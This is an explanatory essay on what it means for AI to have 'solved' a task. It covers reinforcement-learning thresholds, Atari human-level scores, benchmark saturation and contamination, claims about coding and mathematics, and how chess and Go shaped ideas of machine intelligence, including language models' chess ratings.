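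In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) describe a simple way to measure how fast a program learns, which is to count its attempts before it has "solved" the task, meaning that its average score has passed a threshold. They set the threshold for each task "in an ad-hoc way", for instance at 90 per cent of the best score of a very heavily trained program. The leaderboard calls the task of swinging up a pendulum "unsolved" only because nobody set a threshold for it. One user solved a walking-robot task in zero attempts by writing the control rule by hand.

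Passing the CartPole threshold is evidence of how a program performs from starting states like those in the test. Each trial begins with the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts within three degrees of vertical. The result doesn't show what would happen if the pole started at eight degrees, although users can widen the range to test this. Even within the range, 100 trials are only a sample, and a program that fails from one starting state in a hundred has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through all of them without failing. The weak solution of checkers, by contrast, covers every reply an opponent can make.

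### "Human-level" at Atari

Researchers also used a chosen score to decide when programs had reached "human-level" play on the Atari 2600, an early home games console. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN. Its main inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network learned to estimate how much future reward each possible action would bring, counting later points for less, and the program usually took the action with the highest estimate. It stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive moments of play are too similar for it to learn much from them in sequence. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same settings and about 38 days of play for each.

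The human in "human-level" was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, with the sound off. Mnih and colleagues put random play at 0 and the tester at 100:

normalised score = 100 × (program − random) ÷ (human − random).

They counted 75 or more as human-level, and DQN reached it on 29 of the 49 games.

On this scale, scores can grow much larger in some games than in others. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores that researchers still use. In Breakout they are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human, so a program needs 23.3 points to count as human-level. Clearing the first screen, which is worth 448 points, gives a normalised score of about 1,550. In Pong the references are −20.7 and 14.6, and a perfect 21–0 win gives a normalised score of 118.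 An average over many games therefore depends heavily on the few where very large scores are possible.

Two hours is also very little practice. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called the tester a beginner baseline and proposed using human world records instead. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400, while the median score for Rainbow, a leading program of the time, is about 200. On a scale where the world record is 100, Rainbow's median was 4.2, and it beat the record in two games.

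That comparison puts Rainbow at a slight disadvantage, because people set the records over several hours and programs usually had to stop after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow and removed the time limit, its median rose only from 2.61 to 2.83. They had also made the game repeat the program's previous action at random a quarter of the time, because the Atari emulator otherwise responds identically to identical moves, and a program can score well by memorizing a sequence.

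*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a higher average (5,662 against 4,766) but beat the baseline on only 51 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play. Agent57 earned extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller chose among 32 ways of playing, some exploratory and others aimed purely at the score, and learned which worked best in each game. This helped in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point.

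The result showed that one method could learn a wide range of games without failing badly at any of them, but not that it could learn as quickly as a person. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The team also reported the best average reached at any point in training, which is generous to a program whose scores go up and down.

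Beating the tester also meant different things in different games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play gets only 108 on the normalised scale. In many other games, a program could beat the tester by a much larger margin. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that their result "by no means marks the end of Atari research", partly because programs were still far from optimal in some games.

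Later programs needed much less play. In Alien, where the human reference is 7,128 points, Agent57 averaged 3,094 after a billion frames, while the program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) averaged 41,049 after 200 million. World records remained a harder standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one program averaged more than 11,000 on the usual scale, but that none had averaged even 80 per cent of the human records. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) still reported human-normalised scores, on a "challenging set" of ten games.

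### Solved, saturated or flawed

Tests for language models seldom come with a passing score, so researchers more often call them saturated than solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes saturation as leading models quickly reaching near-perfect scores. A saturated test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, was saturated by 2025, when the best models scored over 90 per cent.

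Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions with short, checkable answers and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got past this stage, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

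The best model on the full set in early 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8 per cent. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, acknowledges that the filter partly caused such low scores and drops the word "final". By then, GPT-5 had reached 25.3 per cent, though the developers of models released after the exam had access to the public questions. The paper warns that models have quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other tests.

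Nobody set a passing score for the exam, so no model can solve it the way a program solves CartPole. The score that would count as saturation is also unclear, because some official answers may be wrong and a perfect candidate would lose marks on those. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. They also caution in their *Nature* paper that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

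SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, has a more serious problem. For each task, a model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them and advised other developers to do the same.

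The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which might have been ordinary saturation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two other reasons to distrust the scores, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the record.

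Models could also pass unfairly, because every model OpenAI tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The faulty tests push scores down and the memorised answers push them up, so nobody can tell how much of an 80.9 per cent score reflects programming skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A saturated benchmark may have ranked weaker models correctly before scores neared the maximum, but a flawed one may have misjudged those models too. It is hard to object to replacing a benchmark when models have already seen the answers, even though doing so can look like changing the standard after models have met it.

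### "Coding is largely solved"

Some people now call whole fields solved. In February 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that "coding is largely solved". Wilson (2026), in *Coding Is Solved. Now What?*, quotes the remark but leaves "largely" out of the title. Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 and was submitting 10 to 30 changes a day, all written by Claude Code. A few weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported his estimate that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic.

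These figures measure who writes the code. They are not a test score or a comparison with the best programmers, and they do not show that the code is correct. A person can stop writing code and still spend the day deciding what to build and checking the results. Cherny also has a commercial interest in the claim.

Cherny has made narrower versions of the claim elsewhere. In an interview with Platformer, it covered only the kind of work Cherny does. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, it applied to code resembling what models had seen in training, such as projects that use React and TypeScript, two common tools for building websites. Cherny expected most mainstream projects to follow within months. Like a CartPole result, the narrower claim concerns only conditions similar to those in which the program learned.

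In mathematics, people have used "solved" more strictly, to mean that somebody has proved the answer. Williams (2026) uses it this way in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which is about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

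As with checkers, the proof is far too long for anyone to read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A problem can evidently be solved in the strict sense before anyone understands the solution.

Other writers drew conclusions about mathematics as a whole. The mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI "had overtaken humans" in perhaps their hardest mental pursuit (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). This claim is close to what Schaeffer and Lake meant by practically solved, though Yates does not call mathematics solved. A long record of successes would support the claim better than any single one, and the record was growing. Williams notes that in September OpenAI had released a solution to another famous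 problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, went further and wrote that "mathematicians witness a field die". A proof can settle checkers because the only question is the value of its starting position. Mathematics has no single question of this kind, and proving one theorem leaves others unresolved.

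### What would refute the claim

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Checkers is weakly solved | One line of play that beats the program from the starting position |
| No human can beat a program | One human victory |
| A program is reliably better than all humans | A person who can beat it regularly |
| A program has passed a set score | An error in the scoring |
| The score shows a general ability | Poor results on a new test set |

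A single loss matters less to a claim that a program is the stronger player than to a claim that it has been proven unbeatable. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol and was still the stronger player, but one loss by the checkers program would mean that the proof or the software was wrong. Pelrine's wins against KataGo were more damaging to the claim of superiority than Lee's win against AlphaGo because Pelrine could repeat them.

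A claim to have reached a score is hard to refute because it describes a past result, but it can still be mistaken. The Gym leaderboard lists a car-racing program with an average of 901, just above the threshold of 900, but the program's developers had left in bonus points meant only for training. A retest without the bonus points gave 820.

If the original test was scored correctly, a new test cannot change the result, but it can show that people read too much into it. A CartPole program that passed the original test has still passed it, even if it lets the pole fall when tested on a wider range of starting angles. DQN still reached 75 per cent of the tester's score on 29 games, no matter how far its scores were from the world records.

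"Coding is largely solved" is harder to test because it specifies no score, opponent or set of tasks. Researchers could test Cherny's narrower version by giving Claude Code new React and TypeScript projects and counting how often a programmer had to write the code by hand.

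## How chess and Go changed what people meant by intelligence

For a long time people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and many of the first computer scientists expected that a machine would have to think to beat a champion. After machines beat champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, some people concluded that the games didn't require thought, while others looked for a different game that did.

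### What a winning machine would show

Shannon argued in 1950 that chess was a good place to start, partly because people thought skilful play required "thinking". A machine that played well would therefore force them either to "admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to restrict their concept of thinking further. Shannon did not say which he preferred.

In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in the computer chess history *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, notes that they also required the machine to choose good moves for the right reasons, as part of a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought.

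In another paper that year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. No computer has won the title, since Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov was not in a championship match. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* treats that victory as winning the title and counts the forecast as wrong because it came too late.

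Simon and Newell called machines intelligent before any machine had become a champion at chess or Go. *The Logic Theorist and its children* quotes their claim that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". One of their examples was a program that discovered proofs in logic, including one more elegant than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published. In an earlier speech, reprinted in part in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon counted finding a proof among a scientist's "creative" and "intuitive" activities and said the program was performing them.

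Chess raised high hopes because playing it well seemed to require judgement about which moves to consider. As the Computer History Museum explains, researchers realised very early that the computers of the time were far too slow to search the game exhaustively. A strong program would apparently have to pick out a few promising moves, as people do. Shannon distinguished a "Type A" program, which examines every move to a certain depth, from a "Type B" program, which follows only the likely ones. He expected Type A programs to be slow and weak.

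If he had been right, a champion program would have needed something like a human player's judgement. Instead, computers became fast enough for a mostly Type A program to beat Kasparov. The early researchers had linked chess with thought largely because they underestimated how far search could go.

### Dreyfus and MacHack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, objected in 1965 that programs did not play chess the way people do. A good player, he argued, sees the position as a whole, notices where something important is happening, and only then starts calculating. Programs could only calculate. He also mocked how badly they played, as one had recently lost to a ten-year-old.

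AI researchers replied by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, an MIT program that in 1967 became the first to beat a person in an official tournament. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player, and he lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reported the result under a headline ending "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus".

Ensmenger considers the loss irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger criticism, and this seems right. MacHack could have beaten a weak player whether or not it saw the position as a whole, and nobody claimed that it did. Later research also supported Dreyfus, since according to Ensmenger it indicated that chess players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely instead on recognising patterns. But Deep Blue eventually beat the best human player without playing as people do, so a correct account of human chess was a poor guide to what a machine would need.

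### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

In the mid-1960s Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician in Moscow, had to justify using expensive computer time for a correspondence chess match. He is said to have called chess "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", after the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds quickly and a thousand fit in a bottle. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who had named the field of artificial intelligence, made the comparison famous.

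Simon compared chess to the fruit fly to mean that it was a simple system in which to test ideas about more complicated ones. Ensmenger argues that chess also influenced which questions AI researchers pursued, as the fruit fly had in genetics. Fruit flies were better suited to studying how traits pass from parents to offspring than to studying embryos, and this influenced what geneticists studied.

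Go and checkers also have clear rules and a clear winner, but researchers were drawn to chess partly because it had prestige in the West, a standard notation, a large literature, and numerical ratings that let them show steady progress. Tournaments attracted publicity, especially when American programs played Soviet ones. The publicity was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical report in Britain led to cuts in AI funding.

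Minimax, the look-ahead search in Shannon's design, was also easy to use, and it got stronger on faster computers without any new ideas. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, and a version for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B designs.

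Ensmenger concludes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared", and that research on computer chess produced little fundamental theory. The second claim is too harsh if it includes the theory of games, since the proofs for checkers and Othello both depended on alpha-beta search. It is fairer to say this of psychology, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped to advance. It is hard to know what AI researchers would have discovered if they had spent those years on something else.

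### McCarthy's racing flies

A month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy listed three things human players do that chess programs had dropped or never learned:

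- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good ones, and from about 1969 programmers let the computer examine everything.
- People recognise that a move is bad for the same reason as one they have already rejected. An early Soviet program could do this, but by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times each.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and then consider how the parts affect each other.

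To illustrate the third, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess but that programs could not search it deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. He also blamed sponsors. An American defence official had once asked that a student's dissertation on chess not mention the support of the official's agency.

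McCarthy was right that champion-level chess can be played with far less search than Deep Blue used. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the newest Leela Chess Zero networks play at close to a superhuman level with no search. But programmers achieved this by training networks on enormous numbers of games, rather than by giving programs the three abilities McCarthy listed. He also wrote that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary for Go". AlphaGo had no separate step for this, though its networks may have learned something similar.

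### Hofstadter's reversal

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even at the time, though he says hindsight may have coloured his memory.

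Hofstadter speculated that no program would be able to beat everybody at chess and do nothing else. His claim was clear enough that one such program would refute it.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, who went on to win the match. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said this more than a year before Deep Blue's 1997 victory, although Ensmenger presents it as a response to that victory. Hofstadter therefore gave up the 1979 view before any program had refuted it.

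He had believed that only a generally intelligent program could play chess at the highest level, and that such a program would think. Deep Blue plainly had no general intelligence. He could have broadened his idea of thinking to include it, but he decided instead that playing chess well does not require thought, which was the second of Shannon's two options.

Hofstadter added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. A machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, he said, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". So good chess may still be evidence of thought in a person, who has no other way to play well, even if it isn't in a machine.

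The following year, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used flying to stand for playing chess and flapping for thinking, whereas McDermott used flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the human way of thinking. The comparison works equally well either way, so it can't settle whether Deep Blue thought.

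In Hofstadter's favour, he kept an existing standard when he said that Deep Blue lacked something. The program he imagined in 1979 had moods and wanted to discuss poetry, and Deep Blue could do nothing of the kind.

### Kasparov and Searle on Deep Blue

Kasparov changed his mind more than once. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Ten months later the program Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

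After the 1996 match, Kasparov wrote in the Time essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" in the opening game. Deep Blue had pushed a pawn to a square where he could take it. He saw no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back, but his instincts told him that it would get good play in return. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough to see that it would recover the pawn, so it had not sacrificed anything. Kasparov wondered whether a move he would have made himself was still intelligent if the machine made it for quite different reasons. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already answered that question by insisting that a machine choose its moves for the right reasons.

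One of Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 match unsettled Garry Kasparov. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, it was later explained as a glitch. In his 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. He also observed that people who trained with chess software were "starting to play more like computers". Each time he learned how the machine had found a move, he thought less of its intelligence, although the moves were as good as before.

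The philosopher John Searle argued in 1999 that Deep Blue was not playing chess, however good its moves were. He imagined a man in a room who knows nothing about chess. The man receives strings of symbols, looks them up in a book of instructions and passes other symbols out. He does not know that the symbols represent chess positions and moves, or that he is winning. In Searle's view, the man is not playing chess because the symbols mean nothing to him, and Deep Blue was in the same situation.

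Searle goes further than Hofstadter, who accepted that Deep Blue played chess and denied only that it needed thought to do so. Searle had made the same argument in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. The argument applies to any program, however strong, so whether Deep Blue won or lost had no bearing on it.

### A harder game

After the 1997 match, people who wanted a better test often chose Go. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that July that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat the best human players. McCarthy pointed out that Go offers up to 361 moves in a position, against about 40 in chess, so a program could not examine them all. As late as 2011, Ensmenger reported that some researchers hoped Go would teach them more than chess had. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's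 forecast.

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play. The game, which he introduced in 2002, uses a chess board and chess pieces. The pieces represent animals, ranked from one elephant down to eight rabbits, and a player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side. A stronger piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece, possibly onto one of four trap squares.

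Two of Arimaa's rules were designed to counter the methods of chess programs. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces, so a typical position allows about 17,000 possible turns. Players also arrange their own pieces at the start, in any of nearly 65 million ways, which makes a library of openings almost useless.

Syed offered a prize of about $10,000, open until 2020, for the first program running on ordinary hardware that could beat three strong players. Sharp, which David Wu wrote before he developed KataGo, won it in April 2015, taking seven of the nine games. It used alpha-beta search, the method that was supposed to fail at the game, and had learned from expert games which moves to try first.

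Computers could not beat the best human Arimaa players for about a decade. The game's design made a full search impractical, but this helped the human players only until someone could teach a program which of the 17,000 possible turns to ignore. McCarthy thought chess programmers had given up too soon on this ability to pick out promising moves. The program Sharp learned it from statistics, which left open whether it was anything like human judgement.

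### Move 37

Before his March 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 where professionals would hardly ever place a stone at that stage, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Lee later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," and explained that before this move he had thought of the program as merely a machine that calculated probabilities.

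Nine years after AlphaGo played move 37, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* still called the move "famous and creative". People also spoke of AlphaGo's intuition, usually meaning the moves its policy network suggested.

Move 37 is a poor example of that kind of intuition. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human player choosing the move at about one in 10,000. The part of the program that imitated human instinct rated the move very low, but the search, aided by the value network, selected it anyway. The move was creative if that means finding a good move that experts would have overlooked. This definition concerns only the result, so Deep Blue's pawn push in 1996 might count as creative too. Move 37 does not show that AlphaGo understood it was breaking with convention, which a stricter definition would require.

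Lee reacted much as Kasparov had in 1996. Each saw a machine play a move he hadn't expected and inferred something about its mind. Kasparov took back his praise once he knew how the computer had found the move. AlphaGo's play was harder to dismiss, because nobody could briefly explain what its networks had learned.

Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". The attacks on KataGo a few years later suggested he was too pessimistic, at least about the strongest programs then available to the public.

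### Language models at the chessboard

Chess became a test again when general language models appeared. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people had it play the chess engine Stockfish. ChatGPT made elementary blunders and illegal moves.

In August 2025 Google and its data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. Google said it chose games because a model can't score well by remembering the answers and because the test gets harder as the opponents improve. According to a launch announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, the models played games "not very well atm!" Google conceded that specialised chess engines would beat all of them.

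Eight models entered a three-day knockout. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, in which Grok blundered repeatedly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3½–½, according to Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who provided commentary, said the models were "like a talented child who doesn't know how the pieces move", according to ForkLog. The knockout was mainly for show. The official ranking came from at least 40 games between each pair of models, using text alone and no other software, according to Chessdom.

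Winning that event did not require strong chess. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave o3 a rating of 758, a beginner's level, on its low reasoning setting. In its tests, only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates a human amateur, and some lost to random play.

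### What the bad play meant

Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected chess skill and general intelligence to come together, but in machines each can exist without much of the other. Deep Blue was skilled at chess but had no general intelligence. The models of 2025 could write programs, pass exams and discuss poetry, as Hofstadter's imaginary program wanted to, but they still lost to amateurs at chess.

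The bad play is less clear as evidence of how the models reason. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to apply to chess the reasoning they showed elsewhere, but also found that results varied widely with the wording of the prompt and the format of the conversation. The results therefore partly reflect how well each model handled the way the game was presented.

Playing chess badly would not normally count against a person's intelligence, since many brilliant people play badly. Early language models' illegal moves are more revealing than their poor play. The models could recite the rules but repeatedly broke them, which a person who can recite the rules seldom does. They evidently had no reliable way to connect what they could say about the game with the position on the board.

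People also disagreed about what good play by a language model would show. Liu and colleagues ask whether the models have "genuine strategic reasoning" or mainly excel at pattern recognition, as if the second were inferior. Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, treats pattern recognition as a strength in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. He writes that the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of calculating millions of positions, and that this "mirrors human play". Nearly three decades earlier, critics of Deep Blue had complained that it calculated where people recognise patterns.

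Kelly's evidence is that the models' written reasoning mentions familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This shows that the models can use the vocabulary, but not that the ideas determined their moves.

### The ratings in 2026

Language models improved quickly. Saplin reports in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that by September 2025 GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena rankings.

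The newest figures are from November 2026 and come from ChessBenchLLM, a small independent leaderboard. Models play one another and several engines of known strength, and their ratings approximate Lichess ratings for slow games. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it moves.

| Player | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
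| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 |
| Random moves | – | 400 | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 38 |
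| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 |

The top rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the international scale, the level of a strong club player. This estimate is based on only 13 games, so the true figure could be from about 2040 to 2450. The site's developer also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a consistent weakness.

Illegal moves still affect the results. A model gets one more try after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves rarely lead to checkmate, so it presumably won most of these because its opponent broke the rules. The best models now choose a legal move on the first try more than 99 per cent of the time.

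Language models' chess strength has not closely followed their general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older kind of model that only continues a text, scored higher at chess than GPT-4, which was six months older, and nearly every model released in the two years after it, including o3. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and rated slightly below a player choosing moves at random. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. The model had won 22 games, lost 28 and drawn 11 on the chess leaderboard.

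The ratings also depend on who does the testing. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton had each model play 32 games against eight engines. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its leaderboard rating, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two tests used different opponents and prompts, and small changes in format had already made a big difference in the 2025 study.

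The leading language models now play chess well enough that they would beat most casual players. They remain well below grandmasters, whose median Lichess rating is 2730 in the Princeton comparison, and even further below engines. People outside the companies can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from better general reasoning and how much from training on chess. Versions of Gemini hold the top nine places among language models on the leaderboard, which suggests that something specific to Google's training helped.

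### Moves and reasons

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a language model, Queen, that plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in words. They connected a small general-purpose language model to one of Leela's chess networks and trained it to answer questions about what was on the board. Then they repeated the following procedure seven times:

1. Queen explains a position and names three promising moves.
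2. It explains the three positions that those moves lead to.
3. A second language model combines the explanations into one account of why the best move is best.
4. The researchers discard accounts that lead to illegal or worse moves, using Stockfish to check, and train Queen on the rest.

This is close to backward induction in prose, because Queen's conclusions about later positions become part of its evaluation of the earlier one. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, but most of its skill depends on the chess network. An early version without that network was rated only 514.

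The researchers collected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen chose differently from Leela in 538 of them, so it is not simply copying the network. But the positions were selected so that disagreeing would make little difference, which makes the test better evidence of Queen's independence than of its judgement.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a machine that made good moves for the right reasons, and Queen at least gives reasons for its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from three models, including itself, from 1 to 5 on how accurately they used chess concepts. Queen was the strongest player of the three but scored lowest, at 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have favoured its own explanations.

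## The AI effect: evasion or learning

Kasparov praised one of Deep Blue's moves as a sign of intelligence, then took the praise back when he learned how the computer had found it. Many AI researchers see such reactions as examples of the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The researchers usually mean the term as a complaint that people are avoiding the evidence. The usual reply is that people learned something from the machines about what those abilities require.

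### Tesler's theorem

The best-known wording of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter quoted him as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and called this Tesler's theorem.

Tesler corrected the quotation in *CV*, a list of his work and sayings. His actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. When these people learn that a machine or an animal can do something, they decide that the ability must be something other than intelligence.

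Hofstadter's wording is about which techniques people call AI, and Tesler's is about which abilities they call intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described both in *Machines Who Think*. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems, and she observed that once a machine has solved a problem, people no longer treat solving it as evidence of intelligence. A remark attributed to John McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is about what people call AI. A 2002 remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks is closer to Tesler's. He said that when people understand how a system does something, they say it is just computation.

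The claim about names fits some older technology, such as programs that read printed text or recognise speech. But researchers sometimes dropped the name themselves, because AI had a poor reputation during the funding slumps known as AI winters. The claim fits the 2020s badly, since companies now attach "AI" to products of every kind. We can also learn little about intelligence from what a technology is called, since a post office can stop calling its address reader AI without anyone there changing their mind about whether reading takes intelligence.

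### The case for evasion

After Deep Blue's victory, most people who had expected a chess champion to need thought decided that they had been wrong about chess, rather than that the machine was thinking. If people were only correcting mistakes, they should also sometimes decide that a machine has more of a mind than they had assumed. Lee Sedol did this when he called AlphaGo creative, but such cases seem to be rare.

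The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested in 2004 that people may be motivated by a wish to preserve a special role for themselves. Tesler's mention of animals supports this, because people can't dismiss a clever animal as a mere program.

Taken literally, Tesler's saying also makes machine intelligence impossible by definition. If intelligence is whatever machines can't yet do, then "machines are not intelligent" is true no matter what they can do, and we learn nothing about machines from it.

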